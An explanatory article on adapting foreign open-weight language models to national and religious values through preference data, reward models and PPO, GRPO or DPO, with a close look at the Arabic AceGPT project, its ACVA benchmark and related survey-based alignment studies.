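# Local preference data and reward models for aligning foreign language models with national and religious values

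## How can preference data change the values a foreign model expresses?

A large language model writes text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Those probabilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Several companies publish their models' weights, including Meta (Llama) and Google (Gemma) in the United States, Mistral in France and Alibaba (Qwen) in China. Other developers download these weights and continue the training. Many national language models are built this way from a foreign base model, meaning one whose weights come from a developer in another country.

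A foreign base model already favors some answers to questions about religion, family or authority. Cultural re-alignment is further training meant to move those answers toward the values of a particular country, culture or religion. Much of it relies on preference data, which record which of two answers to a question a judge preferred. The judge may be another language model or a native annotator, a person from the target culture who writes or rates answers in its language.

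### Why a country starts from foreign weights

The plainest reason to adapt a foreign model rather than train one from scratch is that it takes far less computing. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the national models of Singapore and Switzerland, collected training figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM* for governments weighing the choice. The Swiss team trained its Apertus model, with 70 billion weights, from scratch in about 6 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). Adapting Llama to make a version of Singapore's SEA-LION v3 of the same size took about 76,000. Such figures usually cover only the final training run, and the two projects used different chips, but neither point comes close to explaining an eightyfold gap.

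The Singapore team trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, partly to learn how and partly because the first LLaMA's license forbade commercial use. By the time of the second version, better open models were available under looser licenses, and a leading model needed more text than a government team could legally use. For the second and third versions, the team therefore continued training foreign models on Southeast Asian text.

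According to Lu and colleagues, governments want models to handle history and national identity differently, respect religious beliefs and taboos, know local food and customs, and stop assuming that some other country's law applies. Some of these changes concern what a model knows, and others concern the values it expresses. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the question "What is the current immigration rate?" with the question of whether a country should stop immigration. The first has a factual answer, but answering the second means taking a side on what ought to be done. Cultural knowledge, which covers a culture's facts and customs, belongs with the first kind of question. A model can correctly report that most people in a country disapprove of divorce and still ignore that disapproval when advising an unhappy wife there. Teaching it more facts about the country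 would not obviously change the advice.

### Which way the foreign models lean

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) measured the initial cultural bias of six models with a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Its 24 questions yield six scores for a country: power distance (roughly, acceptance of hierarchy), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Luther and Brown ran the questionnaire 20 times per condition on each model, at a setting that makes its answers vary, and averaged the results as Hofstede does for a national sample. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the absolute differences between their six scores. They count a total of 90 or less, an average of at most 15 points per score, as strong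 alignment.

When the prompt mentioned no nationality, the distances came out as follows.

| Model | English prompt, to US | English prompt, to China | Chinese prompt, to US | Chinese prompt, to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 298.5 | 119.5 | 233.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.25 | 245.25 | 145.25 | 195.75 |
| GPT-5 | 76.75 | 222.75 | 98.5 | 213.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 215.5 | 136.5 | 186.0 |
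| GPT-4.1 | 155.0 | 240.0 | 182.75 | 89.25 |
| GPT-4 | 191.75 | 127.75 | 185.25 | 227.75 |

Both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek score closer to the United States than to China, in English and in Chinese. Instructing them to answer as an average person from China narrowed the difference in English but did not reverse it, and in Chinese it moved both models closer to the American scores. By contrast, GPT-4 was closer to China in English, and GPT-4.1 aligned strongly with China in Chinese.

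Twenty simulated questionnaires are a small sample, and with only two countries compared, closeness to the United States might be closeness to rich or English-speaking countries in general. A companion study, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), used six countries. DeepSeek-V3.1, given no nationality, was at a distance of 52 from the United States and 153 from France, the next nearest. A Mistral model fits the pattern less well. It was nearest to Japan and farthest from France, its developer's home, though it was not close to any of the six. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) gives a caution that applies to choosing a base model, which is that a developer's location is not evidence that its model holds the values of the people who live there.

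Earlier work found a similar tilt using a different measure, the World Values Survey (WVS). The European University Institute's data guide, *World Values Survey*, lists seven waves of national sample surveys in more than 90 countries since 1981, all using a common questionnaire on topics such as religion, gender equality, democratization and well-being. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*, is planned to run through 2026. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized the answers on two axes. One runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as autonomy and tolerance.

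*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) asked five GPT models the ten questions behind this map, including ones on respect for authority, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. Of 107 countries and territories, the models came closest to English-speaking and Protestant European ones. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

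Those models were closed, so governments cannot download them. But *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the method on five models with open weights, and their default answers again fell in a narrow, Western-leaning region of the map. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American Gemma model, a Polish Bielik and a Chinese Qwen with WVS respondents from the three countries. No model favored its home country, and the Qwen model's fit with Chinese respondents was the worst of the nine model-country pairs. Qwen was also by far the smallest of the three models, which may explain part of the misfit.

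A government could of course just tell the model whom to speak for. Tao and colleagues tried this, and it cut GPT-4o's average distance to the surveyed countries from 2.42 to 1.57. For 29% of countries it brought no improvement or made matters worse; Finland went from 0.20 to 2.43. Instructions also leave the default as it was for every user who does not write them. Changing the default takes training. (Tao and colleagues warn, too, that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary conversation, a difficulty that hangs over this whole line of work.)

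### From local text to preference pairs

The standard method goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI's researchers first trained GPT-3 on example answers, then trained a second model to predict which outputs human labelers would prefer, and finally used its scores to train the first model further. National projects often add another stage before these three.

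In that stage, further pretraining, the developer takes the foreign weights and continues training them to predict the next word, now on local text. For SEA-LION v3 this meant about 200 billion tokens, or word pieces. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) lists several models made by further pretraining or fine-tuning of a foreign base, including Meltemi and Llama-Krikri for Greek, PersianMind for Persian, Bielik for Polish and AceGPT-v2 for Arabic, whose first version had its own reward model. Local values can enter at this stage only indirectly, through whatever newspapers, sermons or school books take for granted. The gain in knowledge is clearer: *MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural facts in many languages, included a small French experiment whose results are consistent with native-language and regional data improving a model's coverage of a culture. This is not evidence about values, and the Bielik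 result above suggests that a locally adapted model does not necessarily end up closer to local opinion.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects questions with example answers and trains the model to give those answers a higher probability. Whoever writes the answers can put values directly into them. If every example about marriage assumes that the couple's parents have a say, the model will learn to write that way. The mix of examples matters as much as the quality of the best ones. For SEA-LION v3, Lu and colleagues report 12.3 million English instruction pairs and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages. English examples need not carry foreign values (many teach arithmetic or programming), but a project that reuses millions of them is unlikely to have checked. SFT also doesn't require retraining the whole model. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and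 What Signals?* built country-specific versions of a model by training a small add-on for each culture while leaving the original weights frozen. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT generally sets the stances a model takes, which makes it a serious alternative to the methods that follow.

After SFT, the developer gathers preference pairs. The model writes two answers to the same question, and an annotator marks the better one. This lets local people correct the model without writing anything, and comparing answers is often easier than composing them. But an annotator can choose only between the answers on offer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one about how healing takes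 time. If the model produces two secular replies, the annotator's choice will reveal a preference about tone or length, but not about religion. The pair's value gap, meaning the difference in the values its two answers express, is close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers written to express opposing values, then compared their choices with the answers 21 language models gave to the same everyday requests. In every country, people's choices spread across both of Inglehart and Welzel's axes, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. The models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive. When a model wrote four answers to a request, only 15% of the sets included one that leaned traditional, and 30% included one that leaned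 toward survival values. Some models' answers were more traditional in Hindi, so sampling in the local language may help a little.

As a simple remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values," and the two shares rose to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods, which had failed to learn traditional or survival preferences from ordinary samples, then improved markedly. So the foreign models could already produce the missing answers but seldom did so unasked. A national project that pays native annotators but lets the foreign model write both answers in its usual way may be spending its money on annotation when the problem is too little variety in the answers.

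### How a reward model turns choices into scores

A reward model is a network that reads a question and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually train it on preference pairs under an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out along with the rest of the mathematics used here. For two answers A and B to the same question, with scores r(A) and r(B),

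P(B preferred to A) = sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead for B gives a probability near one. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that annotators actually made become as likely as possible.

If 75% of native annotators prefer B to A, the best-fitting scores satisfy sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)) = 0.75, so r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Only this gap has meaning, since adding the same amount to both scores does not change the predicted preference. The gap reflects how many annotators chose B, and a mild preference counts as much as a matter of conscience.

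Local values enter the reward model through these preference labels, but the model is seldom trained from scratch. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual practice of starting from the SFT model and adding one layer that outputs the score. In a national project that adapts a foreign model, the reward model is therefore also built on foreign weights.

### What β does to the foreign model's answers

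The last stage trains the language model to write answers that score well. Left to itself, this would push the model toward whatever odd text happened to please the scorer, so developers add a penalty for straying from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The aim is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the price of moving. A high β holds the model close to the reference, and a low one lets it go.

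This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a search for the probabilities that minimize the average of log(new/reference) − r/β. Up to a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, between the new model and the reference probabilities after each has been multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to one. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two sides are identical. Hence

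new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(r/β).

The formula multiplies the foreign model's original answer probabilities by a factor that depends on the local reward. If the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, the odds of B against A are 1 to 9. With a reward gap of ln 3 in favor of B, training multiplies these odds by exp(ln 3/β), which is 3^(1/β).

| β | Odds of B multiplied by | New odds, B to A | New share of B |
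|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 6,561 to 1 | over 99.9% |

Every row of the table uses the same annotators and judgments, and one annotator in four prefers the foreign answer. The model still gives that answer three times out of four at β = 1, but almost never at β = 0.1. It would match the annotators' split only at β = 1/3, and nothing in the procedure leads a developer to pick that value. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing posts. Those settings were for English-language tasks, but they show that the table's range is realistic.

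When a country is evenly divided on a question and its annotators are too, the reward gap is zero and the foreign model keeps its 90–10 split at any β. With the earlier reward gap, if the reference model gives B only one time in a million, preference training raises that to three in a million at β = 1 and only to about 6% at β = 0.1. The reference model is normally the model after SFT, so the effects of local example answers and local preferences compound. If SFT had first raised B from 10% to 30%, preference training at β = 1 would have raised it to 56% instead of 25%.

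At the other extreme, if every annotator chose B, no finite score gap would fit the data perfectly, and an unconstrained reward model would widen the gap without limit. β therefore restrains the model only if the data include some disagreement. Real training stops well before such limits, and one network has to fit thousands of questions at once, so the formula shows the direction of training but doesn't predict a given model's final behavior.

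### PPO, GRPO and the shortcut

A developer cannot list every possible answer and do the multiplication for each, so proximal policy optimization (PPO) works toward the result by trial and error. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. If the actual score is higher than the estimate, PPO makes the words in the answer more probable. If it is lower, PPO makes them less probable. PPO also clips each update, so once a word's probability has shifted by more than a set fraction in one round, shifting it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective.

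Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model, which is typically as large as the language model itself (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Instead, the language model writes a group of answers to one question. In *RLHF*, Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025) define each answer's advantage as its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers that score above the average more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO saves memory but often needs far more samples per question, because an answer's advantage is measured only against the other answers in its group.

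If the model gives the local answer B only 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight answers will contain no B, and the model can learn nothing about B against A from those groups. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides the size of the local majority. In a group of seven As and one B, where A and B have fixed scores, B's advantage is about 2.6 whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer it. GRPO in this form therefore loses some of the information about how large the majority was, and the formula with exp(r/β) is only a rough guide to its results.

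In both methods, local values influence the model through the reward model's scores and the choice of training questions. If this stage includes no questions about inheritance or blasphemy, for example, a local reward model cannot directly correct the model's answers on those topics.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues proposed. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

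r(answer) = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + a constant that depends only on the question.

Since Bradley–Terry uses nothing but the difference between two rewards, the constant cancels, and what remains is

P(B preferred to A) = sigmoid(β log[new(B)/reference(B)] − β log[new(A)/reference(A)]).

The developer can now train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or sampling during training. In the example, the best fit to a 75% preference again multiplies the odds of B by 3^(1/β), so DPO's target shares are the same as those in the table. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as PPO or better on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion weights. None of those tasks involved national values. DPO also has a drawback for a country that hopes to reuse its annotators' work, because it doesn't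 produce a separate reward model that could score the next foreign base model's answers.

### Where the local judgments come from

The judgment that B is the better answer has to come from outside the mathematics, and projects draw on three main sources for it. Native annotators can compare answers one at a time, but their choices reflect the opinions of whoever was hired. Religious sources, such as scripture and the rulings of scholars, may carry more authority for a believer than any poll, but they seldom address a chatbot's reply to a particular user, so someone must interpret them. Surveys such as the WVS record a national sample's answers to fixed questions, and a developer who wants to train on them has to convert percentages into example answers or preferences.

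A language model can act as the judge by imitating annotators' past choices, checking an answer against a religious text, or favoring the answer that a survey majority would endorse. This is called AI feedback, and it costs far less than paying people for each comparison. Rafailov and colleagues describe a version in which humans contribute only a written rubric. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a judge built on GPT-4o was told to look for a named value, such as secular-rational, and picked the answer closer to it 80 to 91% of the time across five languages. A judge asked only which answer is better for a user in Jordan has to choose the standard itself, and a foreign model may choose the one that the training was meant to replace.

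## What did an Arabic reward model add to Llama 2?

In September 2023 the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data launched AceGPT, an Arabic version of Meta's Llama 2, with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) call it the first open Arabic model to go through further pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning from AI feedback in *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic*. They tested the model with and without reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to examine what the reward model contributed. They published the final paper at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024.

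The Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data's *AceGPT* page presents the project as a service to Chinese companies expanding into the Middle East. A Chinese and Saudi team tried to move Llama 2, an American model, toward Arab values and relied on another American model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to identify those values.

### Arabic text, then GPT-4's answers

Huang and colleagues objected that existing Arabic models had learned largely from instructions translated from English. They asked several models 20 questions in Arabic, such as who the famous writers and poets in history are, and counted the personal names in the answers. Only 3 of the 25 names from Jais-13B, a model developed in the United Arab Emirates, were Arabic, compared with 12 of 45 for GPT-3.5 and 31 of 62 for the finished AceGPT. This count shows which examples a model gives first, but little about what it would approve of.

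The team first continued pretraining Llama 2 in two sizes. They trained the model with 7 billion weights (7B) on 30 billion tokens. Of these, 19.2 billion were Arabic, and the rest were English to preserve the model's ability in that language. They trained the 13B model on only 10 billion tokens, 6 billion of them Arabic, because they were short of computing power.

For SFT, the team collected about 43,000 Arabic questions from Quora and used GPT-4 to answer them in Arabic. It also translated the questions from several standard English instruction sets and used GPT-4 to write new Arabic answers instead of translating the English ones. The team assumed that GPT-4 adapts the content of its answers to the language of the question. When asked in English whether it is forbidden for a woman to confess her love to a man, GPT-4 answered that norms have evolved and that this is increasingly accepted.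 When asked in Arabic, it answered that Islam does not necessarily forbid it if she does so decently, and that she might go through an intermediary such as her family.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reports that earlier studies have repeatedly found that models' survey answers resemble those of Western countries, even when the question is in another language.

The Quora questions were closer to local concerns. The most common personal names in Alpaca, one of the standard instruction sets, included John, John Smith and Alice, while those in the Quora set included Mohammed, Adam and Ali. But Quora supplied only about a fifth of the 629,293 training examples, even with each question counted three times, and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the Quora questions.

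### A reward model without Arab annotators

Huang and colleagues created preference pairs by reusing 40,000 of the Quora questions, having the 7B model write two answers to each, and asking GPT-4 which was better. They told GPT-4 that a good response should be relevant, accurate, helpful and detailed enough, and should "follow Arabic culture, customs, beliefs, and laws."

GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first about 80% of the time, so the team ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and kept only the pairs in which the same answer won both times. This left about 12,000 of the 40,000 pairs.

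Such a high failure rate suggests that the two answers were usually hard to tell apart, as one would expect when the same model wrote both. If so, the pairs that remained were those with an obvious difference. Between two samples from a 7B model, that difference is more likely to be a factual error or a thin reply than a conflict of values. This is an inference, because Huang and colleagues did not measure how much the answers in each pair differed in values.

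GPT-4's labels had a correlation of 0.84 with people's labels on 800 examples. That is high, but it covers all the questions together. If most pairs differed in accuracy or fluency, people and GPT-4 could agree this well overall and still disagree on the few pairs that differed over, say, a wife's duties to her husband.

*Calibrated to Whom?* cites a study that gives some reason to worry about those few. In it, Masoud and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's questionnaire matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. A model's own survey answers need not determine how it judges when told to follow Arab customs. But its judgments would then depend on how accurately it represents those customs, and the AceGPT team did not test this separately on contested questions.

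The reward model's other sources had even less to do with Arab opinion. The team added 12,000 English pairs from public datasets by Anthropic, OpenAI and the OpenAssistant project, partly to keep the reward model from simply learning GPT-4's quirks. People had labeled these pairs, but not to represent Arab views. The starting weights came from Ziya, an open Chinese reward model. Local people's value judgments entered the reward model's training only through whatever GPT-4 had absorbed from Arabic text. The 11 native speakers who worked on the project checked test items and translations and rated finished answers.

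The team then used PPO to train both chat models on another 30,000 Quora questions. The same 7B reward model scored the 13B model's answers, although it had been trained only on pairs written by the 7B chat model. The team set β at 0.01, a tenth of the lowest value in the previous section's table, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model was very weak. Any real limit on drift must have come from the small learning rate and the clipped updates.

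### What ACVA measures

Huang and colleagues tested the result with their own benchmark, Arabic Cultural and Value Alignment (ACVA). It covers more than 50 topics, including 21 countries, Arabic calligraphy, weddings, funerals and Islamic law. They asked GPT-3.5 to write equal numbers of true and false statements on each topic, which produced over 8,000 statements. Arabic speakers reviewed the statements for half of the topics, which produced a "clean set" of 2,486. The model being tested must answer yes to true statements and no to false ones. Its score is an average F1, which combines the share of its yes answers that are correct with the share of true statements it answers yes to.

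Some ACVA statements test cultural knowledge rather than values. One describes the agal as a traditional shoe, which is false because it is the cord that holds a headscarf in place. Another credits the Arabs with founding algebra, which ACVA counts as true.

Other ACVA items come closer to values, but they generalize about the whole Arab world. Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, cites the statement that men and women can sit together in cafés in Arab culture, which ACVA marks as false. ACVA marks as true the statement that Arabs consider Islam an integral part of their cultural identity, which ignores Arab Christians, among others. Huang and colleagues had acknowledged that they overlooked differences within the Arab world.

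Those differences are large. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs country by country. In their data, holding hands in public is acceptable in Lebanon and urban Tunisia but inadvisable in Egypt and Syria. Their native-speaking reviewers rejected 15% of the machine-generated English candidates they examined. Most ACVA items were not reviewed, and although the material was different, this figure gives a rough idea of how many unsuitable items ACVA could contain.

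Huang and colleagues defend the unreviewed items by reporting that models' scores on the full and clean sets correlate at 0.98, but the scores would also correlate if both sets measured the wrong thing. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements, yet it scored only 75.57 on the full set and 79.03 on the clean set. Faulty items may explain part of that shortfall.

Other developers still adopted the ACVA benchmark, and *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) presents it as a measure of cultural alignment. But Hugging Face's *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2* (2025) dropped ACVA after its scores showed signs of saturation, meaning they no longer separated models well. ACVA may also share a flaw that *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports in some Arabic cultural benchmarks, which count stereotypes about a whole nation or gender as correct answers.

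A yes/no quiz also cannot show whether a model answers from the expected viewpoint or only has its facts right. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) had native speakers rate six models' free-form answers to sensitive Arabic questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 and the Arabic model Fanar 2.0 tied at about 3.8 out of 5. When raters gave Gemini a low score, they most often objected to a secular framing or excessive neutrality. Fanar's low scores were most often for misquoted verses, invented sayings of the Prophet and other errors. ACVA is much better suited to catching errors like Fanar's than problems of viewpoint like Gemini's.

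### A 27-point jump and a one-point gain

Huang and colleagues tested each chat model before and after PPO, using ACVA and an Arabic translation of Vicuna-80, a set of 80 general questions. GPT-4 scored the answers as a percentage of GPT-3.5's performance, and three Arabic speakers compared them directly with GPT-3.5's answers.

| Model | ACVA F1 | GPT-4's score | Human raters: win | Tie | Loss |
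|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT only | 42.48 | 92.01% | 27.5% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| 7B, with PPO | 69.53 | 94.82% | 27.5% | 32.9% | 39.6% |
| 13B, SFT only | 74.18 | 95.14% | 19.6% | 37.5% | 42.9% |
| 13B, with PPO | 75.02 | 100.88% | 16.3% | 57.1% | 26.7% |

The 7B model gained 27 points on ACVA without explicit training for the test, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the AI feedback improved its alignment with Arab culture and values. The 13B model gained less than one point. They suggest that the smaller model gained more because it was weaker and had more room to improve, and because the reward model had learned from its answers and so suited it better.

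Elsewhere in the table, on GPT-4's scores for the general questions, the 13B model gained about twice as much as the 7B model from the same reward model. That does not fit the idea that the reward model suited the 7B model better. The 7B model plainly had more room to improve, but that doesn't explain what it had been bad at.

The model may have been bad at answering yes or no, an inference suggested by several of the team's own results. If true and false statements are balanced, random guessing scores about 50, so the model's 42.48 is worse than chance. Ignorance of Arab culture alone should not push the score that low, but a strong tendency to give the same answer every time could, as could replies that contain no usable yes or no.

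Before SFT, the 7B base model scored 68.28 in one of the team's tables and 74.72 in another, with a few worked examples in the prompt to show it the format. The chat model got no examples. It looks as though the base model could already recognize most of the true statements, SFT hid that ability, and PPO restored it. Other models also had trouble with answer format on this test. The team left out Jais-30B-chat because it did not return usable answers, and Llama 2's chat models because they answered Arabic questions in English.

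The comparison of SFT datasets fits this reading too. Huang and colleagues began with the Arabic version of Alpaca, which gave an ACVA score of 50.52, and then added other sets of 40,000 examples. Their comments on the results make sense only if they added each set separately. Quora raised the score to 65.53, the best result, which supports using local questions. But Evol-Instruct, a set of complex general tasks translated from English with no particular Arab content, raised it to 61.72.

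Adding ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, lowered the score to 38.64. The team suspects that the conversations carry Western values, but it seems more likely that long, free-form chats left the smaller model worse at answering a bare yes/no question. The 13B model also had ShareGPT in its SFT data and scored 74.18 before any PPO. If the smaller model had learned Western values from ShareGPT, the larger one should have learned them too.

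Some of the same researchers later saw a similar drop with Llama 3. *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 8B base model scored 76.68 on ACVA with examples in the prompt, but only 57.10 after SFT and without examples. DPO raised the score to 61.53. Preference training evidently does not always reverse such a drop, so part of AceGPT's 27-point gain may have been a real improvement in something else. Counts of yes, no and unusable answers before and after PPO would largely settle this, but the AceGPT paper gives none.

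Huang and colleagues also tested the reward model directly. They gave it a request for a fact about Arab culture, values and laws, and had it score each ACVA statement as the answer. The reward model showed a modest preference for true statements, which was clearest at the top of its range. Among statements that scored above 1, true ones outnumbered false ones by about two to one. The ratio of true to false was 1.1 among those that scored between 0.5 and 1, and still 0.8 among those that scored below 0.

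The human ratings give more information about what PPO changed, though the 80 questions were general and did not test values. After PPO, the 13B model won less often against GPT-3.5 but also lost much less often, and all three raters' tallies moved in that direction. The ratings for the 7B model are hardly usable because, after PPO, one rater called 79 of the 80 comparisons a tie and the other two called none a tie.

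GPT-4 rated the 13B AceGPT model slightly above GPT-3.5, but human raters who expressed a preference chose GPT-3.5 more often. GPT-4 had also labeled the Arabic preference pairs used to train the reward model, so PPO may have partly trained AceGPT to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

For the 13B model, pretraining on Arabic text raised the ACVA score far more than the reward model did. Pretraining increased the base model's score from 65.67 to 76.23, with examples in the prompt both times.

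### Egyptian and American survey answers

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) reports an independent test that comes closer to measuring values. The researchers took 30 questions from the World Values Survey and matched each of 303 Egyptian respondents with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They gave a model a short description of each person and asked it, in Arabic and in English, to answer as that person would. They then compared its answers with the person's real ones, leaving out questions on which the matched Egyptian and American agreed.

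In each table cell, the first number includes partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, and the second counts only exact matches.

| Model | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Egyptians, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt | Americans, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 44.67 / 23.34 | 47.95 / 25.61 | 62.29 / 36.03 | 63.90 / 37.40 |
| AceGPT-13B-Chat | 49.49 / 30.60 | 46.15 / 28.83 | 51.12 / 25.45 | 54.55 / 29.94 |

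In Arabic, AceGPT matched the Egyptians 5 to 7 points better than Llama did, but it matched the Americans 7 to 11 points worse. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that it lost some of Llama's knowledge about the United States. They conclude that AceGPT, like the other models they tested, still fits Americans better. That is true when answers can earn partial credit, but when only exact matches count, AceGPT in Arabic fits the Egyptians better, at 30.60 against 25.45.

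This is the best evidence that AceGPT moved toward the opinions of actual Arabs. But the test measures how well a model plays a person whose background it has been told, not the views it expresses without an assigned role. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward model, because AceGPT had its own pretraining and SFT, and the team built it on the base Llama 2, without the chat training that Meta gave Llama-2-13B-Chat.

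### Moving alignment into the pretraining text

The next version, 1.5, changed the model's vocabulary. Its model card, FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT*, links to *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion* (2024), which describes adding Arabic word pieces step by step during training so that the model can produce Arabic text faster. The card lists small gains on knowledge tests, such as a rise from 40.45 to 40.95 for the 13B base model on translated exam questions, but no test of values.

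Liang, Cai and colleagues, who released their code under the name AceGPT-v2, wanted to clean up objectionable material in the pretraining text instead of correcting the model afterward. They called this native alignment. They first had GPT-4 rewrite 10,000 Arabic passages according to a set of instructions. They then trained a small Qwen model on these examples and used it to rewrite 10 billion tokens of Arabic text. Finally, they trained the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text in several languages, followed by the rewritten Arabic.

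Most of the instructions to GPT-4 concern grammar, formatting, advertisements and web links. The one on culture is to "exclude any content that is illegal or culturally offensive in Arabic contexts." It doesn't specify which view of marriage or inheritance the text should convey. Liang, Cai and colleagues remark that avoiding controversial issues may be a safe strategy, and they define alignment quality as accuracy, fluency and safety, which hardly covers national values. As with AceGPT's reward model, GPT-4 was used to judge what suits Arabs, and this time a Chinese model learned from its judgments.

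The effects on ACVA were small. With examples in the prompt, the 8B base model's score rose from 76.68 to 78.37 and the 70B's from 80.25 to 81.36, but the 70B's score on the clean set fell from 83.70 to 82.58. Qwen1.5-72B, a general model without this treatment, scored 82.24 on the full set. The gains may not come from the rewriting, because the new models were also trained on 100 billion tokens of other text.

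After SFT, and without examples in the prompt, the difference was larger. The natively aligned 8B model scored 66.96, compared with 57.10 for ordinary Llama 3 and 61.53 for ordinary Llama 3 with DPO. Liang, Cai and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison of native alignment and DPO, since the amounts of data differ greatly. Adding DPO to the natively aligned model lowered its score slightly on the full set and raised it slightly on the clean set. All of these scores are well below the base models' scores with examples, so the doubt about answer format applies here too.

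One experiment isolated the effect of rewriting the training text. The team trained copies of Llama 3 8B on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, gave them the same SFT, and had GPT-4 compare their replies to 700 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The copy trained on rewritten text was safer and more helpful, and training on the original text first, then the rewritten text, worked even better. The prompts were translated from an English safety dataset with Baidu's translation service, so the results are evidence about general safety, not Arab values.

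## Do judgments by native speakers work better than translated or general preference data?

A national project that cannot pay its own annotators can download general preference data, much of it in English and labeled by GPT-4. This data may reflect particular values, so it matters how tuning on it affects a model's opinions before the project adds local data.

### General tuning and national slant

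In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at successive stages of training. They used 245 survey questions that national samples in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer choices with the split of answers in each country, on a scale where identical distributions score 100%.

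Before chat training, Llama 2 was 0.3 points more similar to the United States than to Jordan, and in the chat version the difference was 4.5 points. The difference between the United States and China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The model was 2.5 points more similar to Nigeria than to the United States before chat training, but 3.5 points more similar to the United States afterward. Similarity to Germany and Australia, relative to the United States, did not change significantly. The other models showed much the same pattern.

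These shifts are a few points each, and not all of them can be attributed to preference data. Meta never released a version of Llama 2 that had been through SFT but not preference training, and because Ryan and colleagues worked with published models, they could not change one ingredient at a time. They could separate the two stages on a test of different kinds of English, where SFT accounted for most of the change in accuracy. In the test, models had to guess a secret word from a conversation between two players. SFT raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 points on American conversations, 20 on Nigerian ones and 15 on Indian ones, while preference training changed accuracy far less.

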